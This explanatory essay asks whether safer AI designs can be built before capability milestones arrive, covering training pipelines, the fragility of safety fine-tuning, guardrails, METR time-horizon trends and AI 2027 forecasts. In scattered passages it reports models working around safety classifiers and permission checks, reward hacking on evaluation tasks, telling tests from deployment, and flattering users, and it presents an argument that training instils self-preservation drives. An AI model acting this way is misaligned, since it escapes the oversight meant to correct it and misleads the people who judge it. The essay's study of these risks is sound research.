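# Is there time to build safer kinds of AI? Forecasts of capability growth and the schedules of alternative designs

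## The time needed and the time available

In AI safety research, a safer alternative design is an architecture or training method chosen because people can inspect it, check it or argue for its safety better than they can with today's leading models. An AI system's architecture is its parts and how information passes between them. Its training method is the data, objective and procedure used to set its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. Several research groups are working on such designs, while companies keep using the usual methods to improve frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given date.

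A safer design helps only if it is in use before AI reaches the capabilities that make it necessary. The time needed runs from now until people have invented the design, scaled it up, tested it and adopted it. The time available runs from now until AI reaches a stated capability, called the milestone. Both are uncertain, so the question is how likely the time needed is to be shorter than the time available.

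### How companies build frontier models

Nearly all leading models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units whose connections have adjustable strengths, called weights. Most use an architecture called the transformer, in which an "attention" mechanism picks out the most relevant parts of the input. A training algorithm corrects the weights when the network makes errors, over an enormous number of examples. The rules the network follows come from this training rather than from programmers, and they are spread across the weights in a form that people cannot read directly.

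The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes pretraining and post-training, two of the development stages, as those that shape the model itself. In pretraining, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then turns the base model into something people can use. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the outputs it wants and penalises those it does not. The reward may come from human ratings or from an automatic check that a calculation or program is correct. Before release, developers add filters, tools and other software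 around the model.

According to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, an Oxford essay, much of the progress from OpenAI's GPT-1 to GPT-4 came from a millionfold increase in pretraining, but after 2023 the leading companies turned to large amounts of reinforcement learning on top of a pretrained model. This shift matters for safety because reinforcement learning rewards a model for what its outputs achieve, unlike pretraining, which trains it to predict text.

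Anthropic followed the same order for the pair of Claude models it released in September 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) describes pretraining on internet text, other datasets and text from other models, with some filtering, and then post-training to make the model an assistant whose behaviour fits the company's written "constitution".

### Why safety added afterwards may not hold

Most safety training therefore happens when the base model already has much of its capability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research into the mechanisms inside neural networks, describes the result as fragile because safety fine-tuning often acts as a "wrapper" that suppresses behaviour but leaves the underlying capability intact. Further training can then remove this suppression. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) points out that this can happen by accident when developers adapt a model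 to a new task.

Removing harmful statements from the training text is not enough to make a model safe either. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built a small invented world of drugs and health outcomes. They classed a statement as harmful if it started from a dangerous outcome and named a drug that causes it, and they deleted every such statement from the training text. The model still gave harmful answers in 30.6% of attempts when the attacker supplied the opening words of the reply, and in 43.2% after fine-tuning on harmless data. The text still contained legitimate warnings, such as "drug B leads to heart failure", from which the model could infer which drug to name when asked for a cause of heart failure. When the researchers deleted all mentions of dangerous outcomes, both attacks almost stopped working, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from about 73% to 54%.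 The best compromise was to insert short verdicts, "safe" or "unsafe", at regular intervals in the pretraining text. The attacks then succeeded 7.6% and 2.2% of the time, respectively, with accuracy at 75%.

These models had 135 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and their world was artificial. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* also reports that 6.9-billion-parameter models with safety built in from pretraining withstood 10,000 steps of malicious fine-tuning on biological-threat data. So the stage at which safety is introduced does seem to matter. However, experiments like these cannot give us a reason to expect safety against an attack that nobody has tried yet.

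Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that two stages of training favour goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. Human text reflects human drives, including self-preservation, so a network that learns to imitate the text may also imitate the drives. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then rewards outputs for their effect on the people who judge them, so an output can win approval by influencing the judge as well as by being right. Flattery of users is a mild form of this behaviour that already occurs. How far it would go in much more capable systems is still a theoretical question. If the argument is right, though, another round of the same post-training would add to the pressure that caused the problem.

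Companies answer such worries by stacking safeguards, so that if one fails, others can still work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that stacking makes systems more robust and that attacks have become more difficult, though users can still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps. Stacking helps less when the safeguards tend to fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate this with ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail in the same circumstances, that probability is 0.1, the same as for a single technique.

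Dung and Mai then compared seven actual techniques, by argument rather than measurement. They judged that reinforcement learning from human feedback, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and the supervision of a strong model by a weaker one share almost all their weaknesses, because all three rely on the same pipeline of pretraining and fine-tuning. The analysis is exploratory, as they say, but it gives a reason to want a different kind of system even if that system is not very reliable. A design that fails more often can still add more protection than another safeguard of the familiar type if it fails in different circumstances.

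### What a safer design is, and how long one takes

Dung and Mai call approaches "safety by design" if they aim for principled guarantees, which usually means giving up neural networks or departing far from the standard recipe. Safer alternative designs are a wider category that includes systems that are merely easier for people to inspect. One such design is a gatekeeper that allows an AI's action only with formal verification, a computer-checked mathematical proof that the system satisfies a written specification. Another is a goal-free predictor, which only estimates how likely statements are to be true. A third is a readable network, which has so few connections that people can trace how it produces an output. Adding verdicts to pretraining text, as Li and colleagues do, is a borderline case. It changes the training method, but the case for it rests on a lower rate of successful attacks,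 which is the kind of evidence that ordinary safety training also offers.

All of these designs have to pass through four stages. The design stage ends when researchers have a procedure that someone could run, not just a list of properties the system should have. Scaling up then takes that procedure from laboratory models to ones near the frontier. The gap between them is large. The bigger experiment by Li and colleagues used 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of text, while developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A method may also stop working as it is scaled up.

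Distillation, in which a "student" model trains with the help of a "teacher", might reduce the time needed. *Can Native Safety Travel?* reports training an ordinary student model of 1.7 billion parameters with a safety-pretrained teacher. The student then retained its safety better when fine-tuned on maths problems than a counterpart with only the usual safety post-training, and it scored well above the teacher on tests of general ability. If that held at frontier size, developers could do safety pretraining once and pass the benefit on to other models.

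Testing has to establish that the safety argument applies to the system people actually built. For example, a proof about an ideal predictor covers a trained network only to the extent that the network meets the proof's assumptions, and someone has to check those. The system also needs the usual evaluations, but performance in tests before release does not reliably predict performance in use, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that models now distinguish tests from real deployment more often.

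Researchers have least control over adoption, which requires a developer with a working product to accept the safety cost of the safer design, meaning the extra money, delay, lost capability or extra compute (the calculation used to train or run a model). Dung and Mai illustrate this with a deliberately hopeless proposal to build only AI of the 2010 level. Such systems could not cause a catastrophe, but developers would ignore the rule. They expect private companies to refuse high safety costs for fear of falling behind, and see more hope in publicly funded programmes. The stages also overlap, and a failure in testing can send a project back to design, so adding the estimates for the four stages seldom gives the time needed.

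How long a safer design takes to build depends largely on its job. A replacement for the frontier model must match it at writing code, doing research and whatever else customers pay for. A guardrail is a separate system that estimates whether an AI's proposed action is harmful and blocks it if so. It only needs to be good at that one kind of judgement, and the company can keep selling its existing model.

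Anthropic already ships ordinary safeguards as a layer separate from the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. Their successors came out ten weeks later, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes one model with two levels of protection. A rival architecture that had just caught up in September would have had a new model to match in November, whereas developers could have moved a guardrail to the new version after testing it again.

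A guardrail takes less time to develop than a replacement model, but it leaves the existing model unchanged. Guardrails also make errors, and Anthropic accepts that its classifiers block some harmless uses. A guardrail must recognise harm in plans that a more capable system produces, and keep working when that system tries to get around it. In fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it covered, Anthropic's monitoring found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a user's task.

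### Choosing the milestone

The time available depends on the milestone. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. On the review's reading, the later milestone also requires that the economy put the machines to work. From 2026, those dates are 21 and 90 years away.

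Forecasts have since become much shorter. In early 2026, the median forecast on the platform Metaculus was that artificial general intelligence would arrive in about 2033, under criteria less demanding than many definitions. Some heads of leading AI companies expected it within one to four years.

Sarma and colleagues distinguish three events that forecasters often treat as one. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it. People later deploy it widely, and later still it measurably changes productivity, jobs or national security. The gaps between these events vary greatly. American manufacturing took two to four decades to turn the adoption of electricity into higher productivity across the sector, but ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Because a dangerous capability can do harm before wide deployment, a safer design usually needs to be ready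 by the time the capability first exists, though outsiders may not know when that happens.

Different dangers also have different deadlines. In September 2026 Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. A new guardrail design would therefore be too late for the lesser danger, known weapons, but could still be ready in time for the greater danger, novel ones. Researchers who worry about AI in general often choose a different milestone, AI that can do all the work of an AI researcher. From that point AI could speed up its own improvement, and later milestones might follow so quickly that a design that narrowly missed the first would miss the others too.

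### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the milestone is AI that can do all the work of an AI researcher. In this example, where all the numbers are invented, the median time available is 3 years and the median time needed for a replacement design is 4 years. Suppose also that each time follows a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. This distribution suits durations because it excludes negative times and allows long overruns. The standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.7 for the time available and 0.5 for the time needed. The time available then has about two chances in three of falling between 1.5 and 6 years, and the time needed has about the same chance of falling between 2.4 and 6.6 years. Suppose for now that the two times are independent.

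Call the time available A and the time needed N. The design is in time when N is less than A, or equivalently when ln A − ln N is above zero. The difference between two independent bell-curve quantities again follows a bell curve. Its mean here is ln 3 − ln 4, or ln(3/4), which is about −0.29, and its standard deviation is √(0.7² + 0.5²), about 0.86. Hence

P(N < A) = Φ( ln(3/4) / √(0.7² + 0.5²) ) ≈ Φ(−0.33) ≈ 37%

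where Φ(z) is the probability that a bell-curve quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z.

The design has better than one chance in three of being ready in time, although its median time needed is a year longer than the median time available. Someone who compared only the medians might drop it. The chance is this high because the distributions are wide. If both log standard deviations were halved and the medians stayed the same, it would fall to about 25%. If the same idea were used as a guardrail, with a median time needed of 2 years and the original standard deviations, the chance would rise to about 68%. Comparing only the medians would then be too optimistic, because a design that seems to have a year to spare would still be late almost one time in three.

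The lognormal assumption is optimistic in one respect, because it implies that every design will eventually work and be adopted. A real design may never work, or no developer may be willing to adopt it. A one-in-five chance of failing in either way would cut the 37% to about 30%.

It is also doubtful that the time needed and the time available are independent. AI tools that speed up work on frontier models can speed up work on safer designs, so a short time available may go with a short time needed. A shortage of chips would delay both kinds of work. With a correlation ρ between the logarithms of the two times, the variance of their difference becomes 0.7² + 0.5² − 2ρ(0.7)(0.5). At ρ = 0.6 the standard deviation drops from 0.86 to 0.57, and with the original medians the chance of being in time drops from 37% to about 31%. The design with the 4-year median is ready in time only if it takes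 unusually little time relative to the time available, and the correlation makes that less likely. For the 2-year guardrail, the same correlation raises the chance from 68% to about 76%. Faster research therefore helps a late design catch up only if it speeds up work on that design more than work on frontier models.

The correlation could also be negative. A race between companies that pulls researchers and chips towards frontier models would shorten the time available and lengthen the time needed. At ρ = −0.3, the 4-year design has about a 38% chance of being ready in time, almost the same as if the two times were independent. But such a race would probably also shift the medians, which matter far more than the correlation in this example.

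## How METR's task-length trend is turned into a deadline

The example above used an invented median of 3 years for the time available. The best-known way to get a real figure starts with METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. Since March 2025, METR has plotted the length of the tasks each leading model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs for them. The points have risen so regularly that many people extend the line and read off a date. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario AI 2027, calling METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

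### From task times to a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. It measures how difficult the tasks are. The AI usually works several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

The suite that METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical study of METR's data, reports that there are typically about four attempts per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. If one person needs 1 hour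 and another needs 4, the task counts as 2 hours long.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the AI models are tested. Staff connect the model to a scaffold, software that gives it tools and lets it work through many steps, and tune this set-up on a few practice tasks. The model then attempts every task in the main suite six times. Reviewers look for reward hacking, where a model satisfies the scoring program without really doing the task, and correct the affected scores.

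For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = α − β log₂ t

Here t is the human time for a task and p is the model's chance of success. The number α reflects the model's ability, and β is how fast its chances fall each time the task length doubles. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so log₂ t = α/β and the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). At p = 0.8 the left side is ln 4, about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/β). With an invented β of 0.6, that factor is about 5, so a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 2.4 hours.

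The relevant success rate depends on the danger. An attacker who can try again may need only one success in several attempts, but a company that hands research to an AI without checking its work needs a success rate far above 50%. METR finds similar trends at 50% and 80%. It does not report a 99% horizon because a handful of broken tasks could distort the result.

Success rates also vary widely between tasks of similar length. On METR's original suite, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

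### From horizons to a trend

METR next plots the horizons of frontier models against their release dates, on a scale where every doubling covers the same distance, and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time, which METR estimated in March 2025 at about 7 months for the period since 2019. By January 2026, with newer models added, the estimate on the original tasks was 196 days, with a confidence interval of 162 to 223 days.

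That month METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-measured 14 models. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days (129 to 211) to 131 days (107 to 161). For models released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. Some of the apparent acceleration came from the change of tasks. The time horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214, so the trend between them steepened although neither model had changed. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR had to reuse its old estimates for the earliest models.

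A forecaster therefore has to choose which years' trend to extend. Recent years seem more relevant, but their pace may depend on the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, which companies cannot sustain indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic checks can provide the reward used in training. Progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

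The straight line is also an assumption. METR found that exponential growth fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than linear growth or a hyperbolic curve, which approaches infinity at a fixed date. It decided against an S-shaped curve because it had seen no slowdown, and the early part of such a curve gives almost no information about where it will level off. Growth could still slow down, or it could speed up if AI accelerates AI research, which METR's recent study of Anthropic suggests may already be happening.

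### Extrapolating to a working month

If a horizon H₀ doubles every D days, it reaches a target H after D × log₂(H/H₀) days. A common target is a working month of 167 hours, one twelfth of a 2,000-hour working year. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. The target is 13.9 times as long, or 3.8 doublings away.

At 131 days per doubling, 3.8 doublings take about 16 months and end in June 2027. At 7 months per doubling, they take about 27 months and end in spring 2028. The 7 months is rounded up from METR's figure of 196 days, which gives about 24 months. The starting point is also uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The table shows how many months after February 2026 the horizon would reach 167 hours.

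| Doubling time | Starting from 5.3 hours | Starting from 12 hours | Starting from 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days (models since 2024) | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| 131 days (models since 2023) | 21 | 16 | 6 |
| 7 months (models since 2019) | 35 | 27 | 9 |

Uncertainty about where the trend line starts affects the deadline more than uncertainty within any one estimate of its slope. Varying the doubling time across the confidence interval around 131 days moves the central estimate only between 13 and 20 months.

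On 20 November 2026, METR published a new version of the plot based on much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks of about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. Extrapolated nine months from Opus 4.6, the 131-day trend gives a horizon of about 51 hours and the 7-month trend about 29, so a 40-hour week falls between them. This is only a rough check, because the task suite has changed and GPT-6 Astra came out some time before the new plot.

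From 40 hours, a working month is 2.1 doublings away. That takes a little over 7 months at the new rate and a little over 14 at the old one, which gives mid-2027 and early 2028, close to the dates from February. If a month-long horizon were the milestone, there would be less time than the 2 years the earlier example allowed for a guardrail.

### A forecast revised within weeks

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows how hard it is to forecast from the trend even a year ahead. In mid-January, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, forecast the longest time horizon of any AI model at the end of 2026. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra chose a higher median of 24 hours because growth might have sped up, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached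 12 hours, half the median forecast for the end of the year. On 5 March, Cotra raised the forecast to more than 100 hours.

The revision rested on more than the 12-hour estimate, which Cotra considered very noisy. The suite included 19 software tasks that would take people more than 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The revision also drew on the argument that a month-long project can be split among several people fairly well, unlike an hour of debugging, where each step depends on the one before. An AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore manage projects of any size, with some copies planning and others carrying out the pieces. Measured horizons would then grow faster than exponentially. Cotra doubted that this would work completely, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task.

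The task length reported in November, one working week, matches the 80th percentile of the January forecast and is less than half the March figure. The January forecast was too low, and the March forecast now looks too high, at least for the models METR had measured by November. The two forecasts differ by about two doublings, which would move a deadline by 9 months at the faster doubling rate and 14 months at the slower one.

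### Errors in the measurements

METR's figures for how long tasks take humans are least certain for the longest tasks, which largely determine the horizons of the newest models. METR lacked valid measured times for 29% of its 228 tasks and used estimates instead. Of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, only 5 had measured times.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, estimated how much errors in METR's human completion times matter. METR treats each time as exact and leaves out failed attempts. Including those attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the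 same factor doesn't change how fast they double.

That is only partly reassuring for a deadline. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about 5 months at 131 days per doubling. An error that grew with task length would also change the slope of the trend line. For instance, if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, the long tasks would look shorter than they are and growth would look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

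Illegitimate successes have the opposite effect. When METR revised the suite in January, it changed or removed some tasks because their scoring was faulty or models could easily reward-hack them. On the original suite, a model could therefore get credit for work it had not done. Human review reduces the problem, but with few long tasks, each undetected case has a larger effect.

A different problem arises when a model passes nearly every task. Its fitted curve crosses 50% beyond most of the data, so the horizon depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. This is why the interval for Opus 4.6 was so wide. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the 228-task suite. Longer tasks help, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take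 at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

Nguyen and Fithian question METR's assumption that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. They estimated the relationship from the data instead, and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes and stays close to METR's straight line elsewhere. Their version also predicted held-out results better. Lengthening a task from 3 minutes to 30 thus adds much less difficulty for an AI than lengthening it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

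Since GPT-4 started at about 4 minutes, some of the growth since 2023 was through this easy stretch, but growth continued beyond it. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 2 hours in April 2025, and Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours about 10 months later, which is a doubling about every 4 months. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but their result weakens the assumption that going from day-long to month-long tasks will be as hard as earlier increases by the same factor. Almost no data from that range went into the curve.

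### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A broader measure avoids human times altogether. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Like METR's curve, the index uses item-response theory, a family of statistical methods for estimating the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of test questions together. In simplified form, the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

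score = σ( a_b (C_m − D_b) )

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and a_b is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The fitting procedure chooses the values that best reproduce the known scores. Two models need not have taken the same tests, as long as other models link those tests together. Old benchmarks can therefore drop out when they become too easy, and new ones can take their place without breaking the scale.

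An Epoch data insight of September 2026 reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, above the earlier trend and 5 points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, a 5-point gain takes about 4 months. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the new record within days. The index thus shows no sign of a slowdown in late 2026, and it does not depend on METR's few long tasks.

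It does not give a deadline by itself. Nobody knows which score corresponds to an AI that can do all the work of an AI researcher, and a 5-point gain may not make the same practical difference at 170 as at 130. Some forecasters therefore convert points into hours. In METR's formula, α/β grows linearly when the horizon grows exponentially, so the two trends at least have the same shape. If scores rose 14 points a year while the horizon doubled every 131 days, one doubling would be worth about 5 points. With METR's 89-day figure, it would be worth about 3.4. A converted horizon has the uncertainty of both measures and of the conversion.

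### From benchmark tasks to a researcher's job

A horizon of one working month would not mean that an AI could do a month of an employee's job. The people METR times are new to each task and probably take longer than someone who already knows the project. The tasks are also unusual in having clear goals and automatic scoring. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when an automatic check scored it. METR saw similar exponential trends in other fields, but with longer or shorter horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

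Data from inside the AI companies suggest how large the gap may be. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons converted from the Epoch index with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's work, all at 80% success. For the frontier on 1 September 2026, the conversion gave 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's estimate of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's estimate of about 9 minutes. When Naam compared the same models on both sides, the ratios fell to 33 and 41.

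Critics replied that the index may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies, and that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. The last point matters because no model could reach an 80% success rate if more than a fifth of staff requests could not be completed as written. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that OpenAI itself reports weaker performance on employees' tasks than on METR's original suite. If horizons on real work are 33 times shorter than the converted ones and grow equally fast, they would reach any given length about five doublings later. That is a delay of 22 months if each doubling takes 131 days, or 35 months if each takes 7 months. Naam argues that horizons on real work are growing more slowly, which would make the delay longer.

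Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on work that Epoch's staff do. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

METR's November update included tasks that require research judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Models are getting better at designing evaluations, and METR places newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These skills matter for automating AI research, and Cotra gave their absence as a reason why full automation in 2026 was unlikely (about 10%). They also have no doubling time to extrapolate. Newsroom America reports that Matt Putz of METR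 expects trends on such hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish.

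## AI 2027, a scenario that includes a switch to a safer design

METR's trend gives a date for a capability but leaves out what companies and governments will do as that date approaches. A scenario tries to describe both, and the best known is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), which five authors put online in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland ranked first among the forecasters on a RAND leaderboard. In their story, AI systems at an invented American company, OpenBrain, take over AI research during 2027. The company keeps racing in one ending, and in the other it gives up its best model for one whose reasoning people can read. The story therefore has dates for both the danger and a switch to a safer design.

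### How a scenario differs from a trend

A scenario rests on many more assumptions than a trend, whose few assumptions can be tested against each new model. The *AI 2027* authors say they started from the present day and repeatedly asked "what would happen next", then scrapped the result and started again, many times. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people played the companies and governments involved, and collected comments from more than 100 readers. For 2025 and 2026 they mostly extended straight-line trends in compute, algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027 they relied much more on judgement, because in the scenario AI has begun to speed up its own development.

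In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to be right than detailed scenarios, but that working through a specific case in detail is useful even if that case is improbable.

Choosing the most likely next step every time can also make a story move too fast. A stage can overrun by years, but its length can't fall below zero, so its most likely length is usually shorter than its median. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a story has five stages, each following a lognormal distribution with a median of 1 year and a log standard deviation of 0.7. Each stage's most likely length is about 0.6 years, so a story that used that figure for every stage would last about 3 years. But the most likely total is a little over 5 years, and the median total is about 6.

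Lifland told AXRP that the overall pace of *AI 2027* was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, the authors considered 2027 the most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but a footnote gives their medians as 2028 to 2035. Readers who took the title as the central estimate therefore got a deadline one to eight years earlier than those medians.

### The timeline model

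In March 2027, OpenBrain develops a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. The definition doesn't cover other parts of a researcher's job, such as choosing which experiments to run, a skill AI 2027 calls research taste.

To date the milestone, the authors extended METR's time horizons, which had doubled every 7 months from 2019 to 2024 and about every 4 months since. They also allowed for growth faster than exponential, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes r times as long as its predecessor, then n doublings take

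T (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

months. With T = 4 and an invented r of 0.9, ten doublings take 26 months instead of 40. Infinitely many take only 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite on a definite date. The authors' argument for such a curve is that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, and no finite horizon describes a system like that. Even if this is right, it does not tell us when the curve starts to bend. With every other parameter at its median, the original model put the superhuman coder in January 2027 if growth was faster than exponential and in September 2028 if it was not.

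After this milestone, the pace depends on the progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means one week of research with AI help achieves as much as 1.5 weeks without it, including the time experiments take to run. The multiplier applies only to better algorithms, which AI 2027 treats as about half of AI progress, with the other half coming from more compute. A multiplier of 4 therefore makes overall AI progress roughly 2.5 times as fast.

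In the scenario, the multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027. It reaches only 4 with the superhuman coder, even though OpenBrain is then running the equivalent of 50,000 copies of its best programmer at 30 times human speed. Extra programmers add less and less when a shortage of chips delays experiments. The multiplier rises further once the AI systems acquire research taste.

AI 2027 estimates how long human researchers alone would take to get from each milestone to the next, then divides by a multiplier for how much AI speeds up the research, which grows along the way. A step that needed 3 years of human work would take 4 months at an average multiplier of 9. With the median parameters, each doubling of the multiplier takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before. All later doublings together would then take less than two and a half times as long as the first, until physical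 limits stopped the process. In the scenario, AI therefore goes from doing most of a research engineer's work to surpassing people at every task in one year, 2027. AI 2027 estimates that the real pace could be up to five times slower or faster, so the same progress could take from about 10 weeks to 5 years.

### Revised models and revised dates

In July 2025 the forecasters moved their median date for the superhuman coder 1.5 years later. In December they replaced this model with the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). With Lifland's median parameters, the forecast for the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031.

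Most of this five-year change came from corrections to the model, not from new evidence about AI. About two years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI would speed up research before the milestone. The old model ignored diminishing returns, so permanently doubling research effort would have doubled the rate of progress forever. It also overestimated how much intermediate systems would help, partly because of a bug. Slower growth in compute and staff added about a year. Including the compute that experiments need, which the old model left out, added about another year. Changes to other parameters added the remaining year.

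The new model has three stages. The first ends with an "automated coder", which can replace a company's entire coding staff, and its date again depended mainly on METR's horizons. The second ends with a "superhuman AI researcher", which also matches the research taste of the best human researcher and makes human researchers unnecessary. In the third, AI improves itself and may reach superintelligence. The speed of this stage depends on whether research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. With Lifland's median parameters it does not, and if only taste were improving, each doubling of the multiplier would take 20% longer than the last. But in 38% of the simulations the doublings become shorter.

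The forecasts moved earlier again during 2026. The table shows the main changes. All the dates except the scenario's are either medians or what the authors said was likely.

| Forecast made in | Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* scenario | Superhuman coder | March 2027 |
| April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
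| December 2025 | Lifland | Automated coder | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | All the authors of the update | Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027 |

The April entry comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August the project added a method that depends much less on METR's horizons. It starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August, a doubling every 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. That is 21 months, ending in May 2028. If the uplift in August was only 1.2, the top of the range in a METR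 study that METR believed was biased downwards, the date moves to May 2029.

The November revision followed METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, which would put it 5 months ahead of the *AI 2027* story. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this was below 4% even under Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one.

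They then used several methods to estimate when the superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Extending the recent improvement in research taste gave July or September 2027. Extending the AI productivity gains reported by Anthropic's staff gave mid-2028. When they kept only the simulations in which AI speeds up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026, the median was February 2027. That last date deserves the least weight because it comes from the few simulations that fit an observation that was very unlikely under the model. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would arrive before 2028.

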